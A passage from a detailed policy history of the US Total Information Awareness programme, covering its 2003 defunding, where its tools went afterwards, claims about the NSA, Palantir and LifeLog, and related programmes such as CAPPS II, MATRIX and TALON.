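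On 28 July Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan, a fellow Democrat from North Dakota, revealed that Poindexter's office was about to open the Policy Analysis Market, the online exchange planned under its FutureMAP project. Traders could register from 1 August and begin trading on 1 October. Dorgan (2003), in *DARPA and the Futures Market*, told the Senate that the website's examples included whether someone would assassinate the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and whether the king of Jordan would lose his throne. He had first thought the website was a spoof by the satirical newspaper The Onion.

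DARPA wanted to use market forces to forecast events in the Middle East. If traders with good information bet their own money, the price of a contract should reflect how likely they thought the event was. The agency called it "initially a small research program" (Los Angeles Times, 2003). The senators put spending so far at between $650,000 and $750,000, with another $8 million requested. Dorgan said the market would have no intelligence value, but he and Wyden attacked it mainly as repugnant, because traders could profit from the deaths of American soldiers.

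The Pentagon took the site down within hours and cancelled the market the next morning. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told senators "I share your shock". But he also praised DARPA as "brilliantly imaginative" in areas where the department wanted it to be, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*.

Dorgan said at a news conference that neither he nor Wyden had known of the market (Federal Document Clearing House, *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, 2003). By then, FutureMAP had been in an appendix to the May report for ten weeks. Wyden thought opening the market would have defied the spirit of his February law, but he conceded that having a private contractor run it might be a loophole.

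The Senate had already voted to remove TIA's funding before the row over the futures market, so the dates do not support the claim that the market ended the programme. The row did give Wyden and Dorgan a vivid example to use against the House version of the bill, and Dorgan was to sit on the committee that would choose between the House and Senate versions.

It also led to Poindexter's resignation. The Washington Times (2003) reported that a senior defence official told reporters on 30 July that Poindexter would leave because the Iran-Contra furore had made it too difficult for his ideas to get a dispassionate hearing. Rumsfeld had not asked him to go, according to the Los Angeles Times. In a resignation letter quoted by CBS News, Poindexter regretted failing to "reassure the public that we do not intend to spy on them" and hoped Congress would save the less controversial research. He set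 his departure for 29 August.

His departure did not satisfy the two senators. Dorgan said in *Senators Want Poindexter's Shop Closed* (2003) that "the issue wasn't Poindexter" but the ideas, and Wyden still wanted to close the whole office. Poindexter defended TIA publicly for the last time in The New York Times on 10 September. In *Poindexter's Recent Op-Ed Reflects Inconsistencies in Statements regarding Total Information Awareness (TIA)*, EPIC accused him of describing a different programme from the one he had promoted in 2002.

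### The Inspector General's audit

Senators Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, and Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, had joined Grassley in requesting the audit, which ran from January to October 2003. The findings came out on 12 December, ten weeks after the cancellation became law, so they cannot have influenced the vote. They are more useful for explaining how the Pentagon got into this position.

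The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) found no breach of privacy rules and accepted that the technology could prove valuable against terrorism, but it criticised DARPA for treating privacy as someone else's responsibility. The agency had not done a privacy impact assessment, a written study of what personal information a system will use and how its builders will protect it. Aldridge's office had approved TIA without requiring advice from the department's lawyers and privacy specialists, and acted on privacy only after Congress and the public complained. None of the three main development contracts required the contractor to deliver anything on privacy. The auditors warned that DARPA might build tools that no agency could lawfully use without expensive changes.

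Tether objected that the law did not require an assessment. The auditors agreed, because the statute exempted intelligence systems and DARPA was using only intelligence and artificial data, but they still thought an assessment prudent given where the technology was heading. Tether also wanted the report to state outright that DARPA was not developing a system for domestic law enforcement, and he noted that any such use would need approval from Congress. The auditors answered by quoting Aldridge and McHale, two senior officials who had named law enforcement as a future user. The auditors' argument was stronger, because an agency should consider a known user's legal limits before it builds the tool.

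The auditors recommended that the department complete a privacy impact assessment before continuing research of this type and appoint an official to oversee privacy during development. Tether's superior accepted both recommendations, though he considered the two new boards equivalent to an assessment. The auditors wrote that their advice would still apply if the department pursued "similar technologies in the future".

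### The text of section 8131

House and Senate negotiators published their agreement on 24 September. The House passed it that day as part of a $368 billion defence bill, and the Senate passed the bill the next day by 95 votes to 0. The bill became law on 30 September. The Congressional Record prints the TIA clause as section 8131.

Subsection (a) provides that "none of the funds" in that or any other act may go to the Terrorism Information Awareness Program. It exempts "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", the programme in the classified annex. The National Foreign Intelligence Program, the main budget of the intelligence agencies, funds these tools. Under the clause, the programme is "hereby authorized" and funds are "expressly provided" for it. Those words closely match the February law's two conditions for deploying any part of TIA,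 a specific authorisation and a specific appropriation. The drafters seem to have wanted to make the tools legal to deploy as well as exempt them from the ban.

Subsection (b) lets agencies deploy the excepted tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". Because either condition is enough for intelligence work, an agency could use the tools inside the United States if it aimed them only at foreigners, and the clause does not by itself protect an American from an operation conducted entirely abroad. The subsection restricts only "deployment or implementation", so researchers could go on developing the tools without meeting either condition.

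Subsection (c) defines the banned programme to include TIA under both its names, "any successor program" in any department, and the individual components that DARPA had developed. This definition is broad enough to cover the project if it were renamed or moved to another agency. But the clause does not define "successor", so an agency could argue that a similar project with a separate origin was not one.

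The negotiators had combined two quite different bills. The table compares the July House and Senate texts in the Congressional Record with the final law. All three exempted military operations abroad.

| | House, July 2003 | Senate, July 2003 | Final law, September 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on TIA | Could continue | No money | No money, except for the tools in the classified annex |
| Deployment | Only after notice to Congress and specific approval | Only after notice to Congress and specific approval | Annex tools only, without repeating the notice rule |
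| Exception for foreign intelligence | Wholly overseas, or wholly against non-citizens | Wholly against people who are not US persons | Wholly overseas, or wholly against non-citizens |

The final version followed the Senate on funding, but its exception used the House's word "citizens" instead of the Senate's "persons". It therefore did not protect millions of permanent residents, whom the Senate's wording would have covered because they count as US persons.

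### The research that stayed at DARPA

In their explanatory statement, which agencies normally treat as binding, the negotiators ordered the Information Awareness Office closed but allowed DARPA to keep four lines of the office's research. Section 8131 contains neither provision. The table compares the four lines with the fiscal 2003 request, as the Congressional Research Service listed it.

| Research line | Purpose | Request, fiscal 2003 |
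|---|---|---|
| Bio-Event Advanced Leading Indicator Recognition Technology | Spotting a covert biological attack early from health data | $13.5 million |
| Rapid Analytic Wargaming | Simulating conflicts for training and planning | $4.0 million |
| Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment | Predicting how particular foreign terrorist groups will behave | $18.5 million |
| Automated Speech and Text Exploitation in Multiple Languages | Transcribing, translating and searching foreign speech and text | $35.5 million |
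| Total | | $71.5 million |

That is 52 per cent of the $137.5 million requested for the whole office. The estimate is rough because the categories do not match exactly. The translation figure, for instance, includes a battlefield communications project that the negotiators did not name. Congress allowed about half of the office's research, by value, to continue openly. The other $66 million was for the work that alarmed people, including Genisys, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, face and gait recognition, and TIA itself.

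The negotiators declared that the four lines were "not components of TIA for the purposes of section 8131". This was more a legal decision than a description, since DARPA had tied three of the four to TIA by name in its own budget papers. The disease-surveillance project had also raised privacy concerns. Without the declaration, the ban on components might have applied to the four lines.

Congress therefore forbade the Pentagon to build a system for searching Americans' everyday records, and forbade other departments to take it over. It knowingly allowed intelligence agencies to keep developing related tools and to use them on foreigners. The exception was in the public text, and the negotiators stated that their agreement did "not restrict" the use of such tools for counterterrorism intelligence. Most members probably did not know what the tools were, because the description was secret and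 they were voting on an entire defence budget. Wyden defended the exception to Government Executive on the day of the Senate vote, saying it meant that law-abiding Americans would not be "spied on on American soil".

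## What survived the cancellation

The 2003 law let intelligence agencies keep some of TIA's tools but described them only in a classified annex. For more than two years, no one outside government could identify any of them by its new name. Writing in National Journal (February 2006), the reporter Shane Harris used documents and intelligence sources to trace two major pieces of TIA to ARDA, the intelligence agencies' research office at the National Security Agency (NSA).

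### Basketball and Topsail

One part that survived was the prototype, TIA in the strict sense. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm in Arlington, Virginia, had won a $19 million contract in late 2002 to build it. Brian Sharkey, an executive there, had helped Poindexter bring the idea to the Pentagon after the September 11 attacks. When Congress withdrew the money, Sharkey wrote to subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and would let them continue much of their work. Harris's sources identified the sponsor as ARDA. Sharkey's email also renamed the project "Basketball". His colleague Marc Swedenburg reminded staff in another email that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

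The emails show only that the contractors expected to carry on. A public Defense Department document listing research agreements for fiscal 2004 is better evidence that they did. It showed that Basketball was fully funded until at least September 2004 and was being tested at a centre run jointly by ARDA and SAIC, the defence contractor that owned Hicks. It described Basketball as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system", and the full description repeated the wording of TIA's 2002 contract documents. The contractor and the design were the same, so the prototype had moved.

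Genoa II, the software for teams of analysts and policy staff, also went to ARDA, where it was renamed "Topsail". In October 2005 SAIC won a $3.7 million Topsail contract. The government's announcement described the work in almost the same words that Genoa II's managers had used in contracts and budget papers. By February 2006, a spokesman for the Air Force laboratory that administered the contracts had told Harris that Topsail was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds". Harris could not establish whether work on Basketball was continuing.

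### Link discovery and ARDA's own research

Two years before Harris, Sniffen had found that other research survived. People with direct knowledge of the contracts told him that it included some of the 18 projects in Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery. They did not name the projects or say who was now paying for them, so this evidence is weaker than Harris's. The transfers did not protect every contractor's funding. Doug Lenat, president of the Texas company Cycorp, said the closure of Poindexter's office had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit in our budget".

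ARDA also ran its own programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, on which it had spent the $64 million in contracts that went partly to Poindexter's researchers. The three-and-a-half-year contracts paid for software to extract information from text, speech, video, maps and chemical formulas in collections of "typically a petabyte or more". One petabyte would fill the Library of Congress more than 50 times, according to Sniffen. ARDA said it had given the researchers no government or private data. Congress left this programme alone. Its survival is not evidence of a transfer, because it had never belonged to TIA, but it meant that similar research would have continued even if Congress had allowed no exception.

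George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, founded ARDA in 1998. In 2004 it employed only eight technologists, and its budget was secret. In 2006 the government renamed it the Disruptive Technology Office and moved it from the NSA to the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees all the intelligence agencies. At the end of 2007 it became part of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which still funds research for those agencies.

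### Tangram

Under its second name, the office started Tangram, a project that looked much like TIA. Harris described it in *Agency explores new tool to connect intelligence dots* (Government Executive, 2006). Tangram was to combine existing methods of detecting terrorists into one system that would choose the best method for each problem and run continuously. A document for prospective contractors listed several TIA projects, under their new names, as research that Tangram would build on. The office awarded three contracts worth almost $12 million. Two of the winners had been principal contractors on TIA, and the third had worked on Genoa, the forerunner of Genoa II. Robert Popp, once Poindexter's deputy, thought Tangram's designers were "doing something very similar in concept".

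A week later, the intelligence director's office complained in a letter to National Journal's editor (ODNI, 2006). The office denied that Tangram would have access to records of people's private communications and financial transactions, and insisted that lawyers and a civil liberties office supervised the research. It also said Tangram's budget was a fraction of the $49 million Harris had reported, but the letter did not dispute that Tangram built on TIA.

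In their document, the contractors were unusually frank about how little the earlier research had achieved. They wrote that the software was "very successful" at finding the rest of a terrorist group if analysts already knew one member, but had no good way to decide whom to suspect if they knew nobody. Researchers had tried scoring a whole network of people at once, an approach close to the one in Jensen's simulation, but the contractors judged existing techniques "far too simple" for real problems. Three years after the vote in Congress, the software could extend a suspect-based search but could not find sleeper cells, although the need to find them had been DARPA's main argument for pattern-based search.

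ODNI told Congress in a report on data mining covering the year to January 2009 that Tangram had also ended, along with the relevant part of a programme called Knowledge Discovery and Dissemination. A later ODNI report described a programme also named Knowledge Discovery and Dissemination as new in 2009, and it was still running in 2011, according to KDnuggets (2012), a data-mining news site. A programme's name is evidently a poor guide to whether its work continued. There is no public evidence that the 2009 programme used TIA's software or contracts.

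### The rest of Poindexter's office

DARPA openly kept the four lines of research that Congress had spared. Soon after the vote, IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* counted them as eight programmes, five of them on language, and put the combined request for fiscal 2004 at $51.2 million. That was about 30 per cent of the $169 million planned for all the programmes, down from 52 per cent in the previous year's request. In 2005 DARPA started a larger language programme, Global Autonomous Language Exploitation, which took over much of the earlier work on transcribing and translating foreign broadcasts and text.

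The negotiators had not put biometric research on the list of work that DARPA could keep. IEEE Spectrum reported that a $1 million project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which tried to recognise people by the way they walk, had already lost its funding after newspapers ridiculed it. Government face-recognition research continued elsewhere, and in 2014 IARPA began Janus, a programme to identify people in ordinary photographs and video. Janus had a similar aim to DARPA's Human Identification at a Distance, but it began more than a decade later under a different sponsor, so IARPA at most rebuilt the earlier programme rather than continuing it.

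IARPA also revived the idea behind the futures market. In 2010 it launched Aggregative Contingent Estimation, which tested ways of combining many people's forecasts of world events. One of its teams, at George Mason University, ran a prediction market and included Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked on the Policy Analysis Market. Traders in the new market staked points instead of money, which removed the senators' main objection. The revival caused no comparable outcry.

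### The lost privacy research

The privacy research was the clearest loss among the work Poindexter's office had funded. The Associated Press report *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed* (CBS News, 2004) described what happened to the two privacy projects. Teresa Lunt's team at the Palo Alto Research Center was designing the "privacy appliance" for Genisys. Latanya Sweeney of Carnegie Mellon University had written software to hide patients' names in DARPA's disease-surveillance project.

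Lunt offered to adapt her work for Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. She said ARDA replied that "they don't want to get into any area Congress doesn't want to fund". This reason is strange because ARDA had just taken over Basketball and Genoa II. A possible explanation is that the exception in the 2003 law covered tools for processing, analysis and collaboration but did not mention privacy, so an official could read it as protecting the search software but not the safeguards. Congress is very unlikely to have intended that, because the intelligence authorisation law passed that autumn said agencies should develop privacy safeguards alongside the tools, "not as an afterthought".

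Sweeney's case is odder, because Congress had explicitly allowed the disease-surveillance project to continue. DARPA had paid for her software but not for a public field test. Officials from several agencies showed interest in the software but, by her account, offered "zero dollars".

The National Research Council later concluded that Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view and blocked money for research on protecting privacy, an outcome it called ironic. The council relied on Harris's article for its account of the transfers, so it does not independently corroborate them, but it did confirm that work on the privacy appliance had stopped.

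The council also doubted how well the appliance would have worked. Making each database safe does not make the combined data safe, and the designers had given few details of how they would hide identities while leaving analysts something useful. Congress therefore stopped promising research that had not yet produced a finished safeguard. The loss still mattered, because the research included the most advanced privacy protections anyone was developing for such tools.

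Intelligence agencies resumed research on privacy technology after a gap of several years, during which work on the search tools had continued without it. ODNI's 2006 letter mentioned workshops on privacy technology, and the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Report Details Data Mining Programs* (2008) quoted a statement that IARPA was "investing in projects that develop privacy protecting technologies". By 2011, according to KDnuggets, IARPA had a Security and Privacy Assurance programme.

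### Did TIA's tools feed the NSA's surveillance?

In December 2005 The New York Times revealed that the NSA had been intercepting some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Two months later Harris showed that parts of TIA had gone to an office inside the NSA's headquarters, and many people assumed both stories described the same programme.

There was some reason to think the NSA had used TIA's tools for domestic eavesdropping. The agency had belonged to the network on which analysts tested them. Tom Armour, who had managed Genoa II, told Harris that ARDA had pursued technology for analysing large amounts of phone and email traffic: "That's, in fact, what the interest is." But Harris wrote that his documents did not show the NSA using the tools this way. Popp said the agency had not done so as part of his research. When Harris asked whether it might have done so separately,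 Popp answered, "I can't speak to that."

The strongest later evidence came from a Wall Street Journal article, *NSA's Domestic Spying Grows As Agency Sweeps Up Data* (Gorman, 2008), which reported that the NSA was building "essentially the same system" as TIA. Current and former officials said the agency searched records of emails, web searches, bank transfers, card payments, travel and telephone calls for suspicious patterns. They also said that some TIA research had moved to the NSA's secret budget, where it strengthened similar work. A former official who knew TIA well said that "when it got taken apart, it didn't get thrown away". The NSA's version lacked the limits on broad searches that TIA's developers had been researching.

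Gorman makes a good case that the NSA's programmes resembled TIA, since two current officials said so independently of Harris's documents. The evidence that TIA's software made them possible is much weaker. None of the officials named a tool or a contract, and President Bush had authorised the warrantless programme in October 2001, three months before Poindexter's office opened. The NSA had also been receiving financial records from the Treasury since the early 1990s, and after September 11 it began to search them for patterns as well as for particular suspects. Senator Kit Bond of Missouri, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, objected to treating a group of separately authorised programmes as "a mythical 'big brother' program".

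The 2003 exception also did not allow agencies to use the surviving tools to search Americans' phone records in the United States. The NSA might have ignored that limit, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. The available evidence suggests that the NSA built a system similar to TIA mainly from its own programmes and may have added some of TIA's research.

### Palantir

A common claim is that TIA survived as a private company, Palantir Technologies. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Alex Karp, a former classmate, set up Palantir to help intelligence agencies combine their data and find terrorists. In *A Palantir Primer*, Neuburger asserts that they created it "to privatize and house" TIA, and points to its founding in 2003 and its early money from the CIA.

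Palantir's founders met Poindexter. Sharon Weinberger interviewed him about it for a New York magazine article, excerpted in Climateer Investing's *Is Palantir's Crystal Ball Just Smoke and Mirrors?* (2020). Richard Perle, an old colleague from the Reagan administration, telephoned Poindexter in 2003 to introduce them. Poindexter liked their ideas for the user interface but thought the software left too much sorting to the analyst. He suggested that they work with one of TIA's contractors, but they declined. He recalled them as "a bunch of young, arrogant guys" who were "convinced they could do it all."

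This is only Poindexter's side, and Palantir declined to comment. But Poindexter, widely called the godfather of modern surveillance, had little to gain by denying that a company preparing to sell its shares had used his work. The software also had a different origin. In 2000 PayPal's engineers found that algorithms alone could not keep up with fraudsters, so they wrote a program called Igor that flagged suspicious payments for people to check. Thiel wanted to apply it to terrorists' finances. In an early brochure, which dates the company to 2004, Palantir said it began from the idea that the human mind is best at finding patterns and computers are best at managing data. Poindexter had wanted computers to do much more of the pattern-finding.

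Palantir's founding date is poor evidence too. Wikipedia gives it as 6 May 2003, when TIA was still running and Congress had not yet voted to cut off its funding. In-Q-Tel, the investment firm set up by the CIA, put an estimated $2 million into Palantir a few years later. That shows the CIA wanted software for combining data from many sources, but it does not connect Palantir to TIA's contracts, staff or code. The author Mark Bowden wrote that Palantir "elegantly accomplished what TIA had set out to do". If that is right, the company rebuilt part of TIA's function without inheriting the programme.

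### LifeLog and Facebook

Even less evidence supports the claim that another DARPA project, LifeLog, turned into Facebook. LifeLog was meant to create a searchable record of everything a person did, including emails, phone calls, purchases and movements. DARPA planned for researchers to test it on themselves. Journalists often grouped LifeLog with TIA, but a different DARPA office ran it and officials said the two were not connected. Trench Art, a newsletter, reports that DARPA's director, Tony Tether, cancelled LifeLog in February 2004 and that a spokeswoman attributed the decision to a "change in priorities".

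Wired reported LifeLog's cancellation on 4 February 2004, the day Facebook opened at Harvard. Gatz (2026) points out in *The Real Story of Feb. 4, 2004* that DARPA had already closed LifeLog by then, so Facebook's launch coincided with the article, not the closure. IEEE Spectrum had listed LifeLog as defunded months before. Facebook must also have been in development before that day. People who believe LifeLog was transferred to Facebook sometimes cite Thiel, Facebook's first major outside investor and a founder of Palantir, but his investments do not link either company to LifeLog. No contract, employee or software is known to have gone from LifeLog to Facebook.

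LifeLog had a military successor. By September 2004 DARPA was planning the Advanced Soldier Sensor Information System and Technology project, which would use sensors in soldiers' gear to record what they saw, said and did in combat, according to Reason's *LifeLog Goes to War?*. Aftergood wrote in *PENTAGON'S LIFELOG REVIVED?* (2004) that when a Pentagon project fails the first time, "you can be sure it'll be back". He thought the new version had a more plausible purpose. It was also much less intrusive, since it would record soldiers on duty instead of a person's whole life.

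### Was it a shell game?

Aftergood criticised Congress because officials could claim to have ended TIA "while for all practical purposes the identical work is continuing". Work on the prototype and Genoa II did continue. It is harder to say whether anyone acted dishonestly, because the exception was in the public text of the law. IEEE Spectrum reported it within weeks and quoted David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who said of the government's data-mining projects that closing Poindexter's office "drives them underground".

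The details stayed secret, even from people whose job was to know them. In *Data Mining and Homeland Security*, Seifert (2006) could tell Congress only that "unspecified subcomponents" of TIA might continue in the classified budget, three years after the vote. In February 2006 Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, John Negroponte, and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. Both said they did not know. Negroponte's deputy, Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, said, "I'd like to answer in closed session."

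Topsail fits the exception easily because it was a collaboration tool. Basketball is harder to fit, because the law banned TIA by name, together with any successor, and Basketball was the same prototype from the same contractor. The classified annex probably covered it, since ARDA drew its money from the intelligence budget that the exception named. That would mean Congress publicly banned a project and secretly paid for it in the same law. If the annex did not cover it, ARDA was breaking the ban. The transfer was therefore probably legal, but "shell game" is a fair description of what the public saw.

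The phrase is less fair to the vote as a whole. Two parts of the programme had frightened people most: Genisys, the project for querying many databases as one, and the experiments on searching everyday purchases. Nobody has documented either continuing elsewhere. The table shows what is known about each part.

| Component | New name or home | Last documented date | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
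| TIA prototype | Basketball, at ARDA | September 2004 | Strong: contractors' emails, a public funding document and identical contract wording |
| Genoa II | Topsail, at ARDA | February 2006, when it was losing its funding | Strong: a contract award, near-identical wording and an Air Force spokesman |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Some of its 18 projects went to unnamed intelligence offices | February 2004 | Moderate: people who knew the contracts, but no documents |
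| TIA's overall design | Tangram, under ODNI | Ended by January 2009 | Moderate: a planning document that cites TIA research, and two shared contractors |
| Genisys | None known | September 2003 | No evidence that it survived |
| Scalable Social Network Analysis | None known; the NSA had its own version | September 2003 | No evidence that it survived |
| Genisys Privacy Protection | None; IARPA later funded other privacy research | March 2004 | Strong evidence that it ended: its lead researcher and the National Research Council |
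| Disease surveillance | DARPA, with its privacy software unused | Fiscal 2004 | Strong: the negotiators' published list |
| Two wargaming projects | DARPA | Fiscal 2004 | Strong: the negotiators' published list |
| Speech and translation | DARPA, later Global Autonomous Language Exploitation | 2005, when the later programme began | Strong: both programmes were public |
| Human Identification at a Distance | None known; IARPA began similar research in 2014 | Autumn 2003 | Moderate evidence that it ended: a press report on one project, and its absence from the negotiators' list |
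| FutureMAP | None; IARPA funded similar research from 2010 | July 2003 | Strong evidence that the market ended: the Pentagon cancelled it publicly |

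## Four other American programmes closed between 2004 and 2008

While parts of TIA were moving to intelligence offices, four other American programmes met similar protests and closed. They were technically modest. Two of them, the airline screening system CAPPS II and the police database MATRIX, used ordinary commercial technology, and Sniffen described the research funded by Poindexter's office and ARDA as "vastly more powerful". But DARPA had tested its searches for patterns in everyday purchases only on invented people, while these four programmes used real people's records or were about to.

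| Programme | Who ran it | Purpose | Closed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPPS II | Department of Homeland Security | Rating the risk posed by each airline passenger | 2004 | Moved to Secure Flight and narrowed; risk ratings later rebuilt |
| MATRIX | A group of states, with federal money | Searching several states' police and public records at once | April 2005 | Network between states ended; search software moved to two states' own contracts |
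| TALON | Department of Defense | Collecting reports of suspicious activity near military sites | September 2007 | Moved to the FBI and narrowed |
| ADVISE | Department of Homeland Security | Finding links in very large stores of data | September 2007 | Ended, with no documented successor |

### CAPPS II and Secure Flight

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of Homeland Security that screens airline passengers, designed the second Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS II) to decide how closely to check each traveller. Airlines would pass on each passenger's name, home address, telephone number and date of birth. Companies that sell personal records would compare these details with their own files and return a score for how likely the passenger was to have given a true identity. TSA would then check government records and give the passenger a colour: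 green for ordinary screening, yellow for extra checks, or red for a refusal to board.

Critics objected that commercial files are full of mistakes and that passengers would struggle to find out why they had received a bad rating. JetBlue added to the controversy in September 2003, when it admitted giving millions of passenger records to an Army contractor for a separate data-mining study. Congress then barred TSA from deploying CAPPS II until GAO had reviewed eight issues, including accuracy, privacy and passengers' right to appeal. In February 2004 GAO found that TSA had fully dealt with only one of them, and the department abandoned CAPPS II that summer.

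TSA announced a replacement, Secure Flight, within months. Its stated aim was now only to compare passengers' names with terrorist watch lists, so Fox News' *Homeland Security Dept Admits It Violated Privacy Act for Airline Passenger Data* was slightly unfair to describe it as CAPPS II "tweaked and renamed". But from autumn 2004 to spring 2005, TSA still tested whether commercial records could improve the system. GAO (2005) found that a contractor had collected more than 100 million of these records for the test, including names, birth dates and telephone numbers, without informing the public. The ACLU complained that TSA had done this despite a ban from Congress and its own promises.

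GAO raised the problem with TSA on 10 June 2005, and TSA published fuller privacy notices twelve days later, when the contractor already had the records. The DHS Privacy Office reached a similar conclusion in its *Secure Flight Report* (2006). It found that there was no "firewall" of the kind the public had been led to expect, and that some people whose records came from data brokers had received no notice. According to Fox News, the office avoided the word "violate" but wrote that TSA "announced one testing program, but conducted an entirely different one".

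Secure Flight also had ordinary management problems. GAO told Congress in 2006 that TSA had not fully defined the system's requirements. TSA suspended development that year, as Route Fifty's *DHS* (2006) reported. Congress had meanwhile raised the number of conditions to ten and still required GAO's approval before launch. This requirement was a stronger check than the ban on TIA because it applied to any domestic passenger screening system, whatever TSA called it.

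The system that went into service in 2009 was much narrower than CAPPS II. It took over the matching of passengers against watch lists from the airlines, using names, birth dates and sex but no commercial records. Risk ratings returned within a few years, however. TSA began using intelligence and travel data to pick out some passengers who were on no watch list, and it now sorts travellers into high, low and unknown risk, with quicker screening for the low-risk group.

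The public outcry therefore put a lasting end to checking passengers' identities against data brokers' files, the most disputed part of CAPPS II, but it only temporarily stopped the government from rating passengers by risk. The programme that now rates them descends directly from CAPPS II, which the government abandoned.

### MATRIX

MATRIX began with state police forces. The DHS Privacy Office's *MATRIX Report* (2006) traces it to meetings after September 11 at which state officials discussed how to share records. In May 2002 a coalition of 13 states, including California, Texas, New York and Florida, decided to link criminal and public databases. That October the coalition named the project the Multistate Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange and sought federal money. The Justice Department gave $4 million and the Department of Homeland Security gave $8 million.

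Seisint, a data company, held the records on its premises and supplied the search software. An investigator could look up a person's criminal history, driving licence, vehicle registration, prison record and photograph together, instead of asking several agencies in several states. Police could already get each of these records without a subpoena or court order. MATRIX made the records easier to gather, which weakened the "practical obscurity" that the Department of Defense had admitted TIA could remove.

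The project's name and the way its supporters promoted it invited suspicion. *Matrix Unloaded*, a 2005 commentary, described a four-billion-record database that searched people's credit card records and marriage licences. The privacy office denied that MATRIX held any financial or medical information. GAO's description lists police, prison and motor vehicle records, which supports the denial, though GAO did not present the list as complete. *Matrix Unloaded* also recalled revelations that the project's founder had been linked to drug smugglers in the 1980s.

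The privacy office had a stake in the project, since its own department had paid for two-thirds of it, but it still blamed the organisers for much of the trouble. They launched the pilot in July 2003 and approved a privacy policy only in November. They did not require audits until May 2004, and then let states audit themselves. Only three states were known to have done so. The Congressional Research Service's *The Multi-State Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange (MATRIX) Pilot Project* also found it unclear whether the designers had tried to prevent unnecessary intrusions on privacy.

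The board that ran MATRIX responded to criticism. In April 2004 it decided to let each state keep its own data instead of storing everything at Seisint. In early 2005 it invited privacy experts to review the project and, on their advice, made investigators enter a case name before each search so that auditors could check the reason for the search. The experts thought supporters had oversold MATRIX as a way to find terrorists by their patterns of behaviour, when its real value was speeding up ordinary investigations. They also suggested that future projects choose less inflammatory names.

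Only 2.6 per cent of the cases police investigated with MATRIX concerned terrorism, while most involved fraud, robbery and other ordinary crimes. The 17 federal investigators in Florida who had licences to use the system searched it a total of 11 times. These figures are good evidence against the fear that federal agents were using MATRIX to watch the whole population. They are also evidence of a different problem, because the government had paid for a counterterrorism system and police used it mostly for other crimes.

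The number of participating states fell from the original 13 to six by February 2004, according to Sniffen's count, and to five by May. Only Connecticut, Florida, Ohio and Pennsylvania remained when the system shut down on 15 April 2005. The Associated Press' *MATRIX Grant for terrorism database expires* attributed the departures to privacy concerns, legal problems and cost, and the closure to the end of the federal grant.

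The privacy office thought the project stopped largely because it lacked a proper privacy policy. That is consistent with the project running out of money. A pilot project can usually look for more funding, but MATRIX had lost most of the states that might have contributed. The public outcry affected the project mainly through state governments, each of which could leave without waiting for Congress.

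*Matrix Unloaded* said "Score one for the good guys", but the victory was partial. The network between states ended, so a detective in Ohio could no longer use it to search Florida's records. However, LexisNexis, a much larger data company that had bought Seisint in September 2004, kept the search software. Florida and Ohio each signed a new contract, with a new budget, to go on using the software with their own data.

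### TALON

TALON collected reports of suspicious activity. The Air Force devised the report form in 2001 for a neighbourhood watch scheme around its bases, and in May 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, extended its use to the whole department. A guard who saw the same car drive up to a gate and turn round four times in two weeks could file a report. If the car appeared at another base, an analyst might notice the connection. The unchecked reports went to a database run by the Counterintelligence Field Activity (CIFA), a Pentagon office set up in 2002 to protect the department from spies and terrorists.

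On 13 December 2005 NBC News revealed a 400-page Pentagon document listing more than 1,500 "suspicious incidents". One incident, classed as a threat, was a meeting of activists in Lake Worth, Florida, who planned to protest against military recruiting at local high schools. Other entries covered Quakers, church groups and students opposed to the Iraq war. Two days after the broadcast, a spokesman acknowledged in the Department of Defense's *DoD Orders Review of Anti-Threat Intel-Gathering System* (2005) that the database seemed to contain material that "shouldn't have been left there".

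The Pentagon first estimated that it had wrongly kept less than 2 per cent of 13,000 reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Threat Database Kept Reports It Shouldn't Have*. But by April 2007 CIFA had deleted 5,231 reports, or about 40 per cent, according to an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, *The Threat and Local Observation Notice (TALON) Report Program* (2007). Some of the deleted reports had been proper when guards filed them. They described innocent incidents, such as tourists taking photographs, and CIFA had kept them even after investigators explained what had happened.

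Pentagon rules required CIFA to destroy information about people outside the department within 90 days unless it had a specific reason to keep it. CIFA had adapted its database from one that tracked foreign visitors, and the software could not flag reports due for review or let analysts delete them. CIFA deleted nothing before December 2005. The auditors said this broke regulations but not the law, and concluded that the Pentagon had gathered the reports legally, for police work and the protection of its bases.

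The auditors' defence of the protest reports is weaker. They examined 1,131 deleted reports and classed 263 as concerning protests. Of these, 157 described something that had happened, and 75 of those involved crimes, violence or police intervention. The auditors argued that this showed why commanders needed warning of demonstrations. But they had counted vandalism, theft and violence against recruiting offices as protests, which was bound to raise the share involving crime. CIFA had looked for reports that referred to protests or demonstrations and found only 186. The 77 extra reports could account for nearly all the crimes, although the audit does not break them down. Even by the auditors' count, more than two-thirds of the protest reports recorded no crime.

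CIFA had begun reviewing the database in September 2005 and started deleting reports eleven days before the broadcast, so the clean-up was under way before the outcry. The outcry led to much tighter rules. From March 2006 TALON could accept only reports of possible international terrorism, and the number filed fell from an average of 49 a month to seven.

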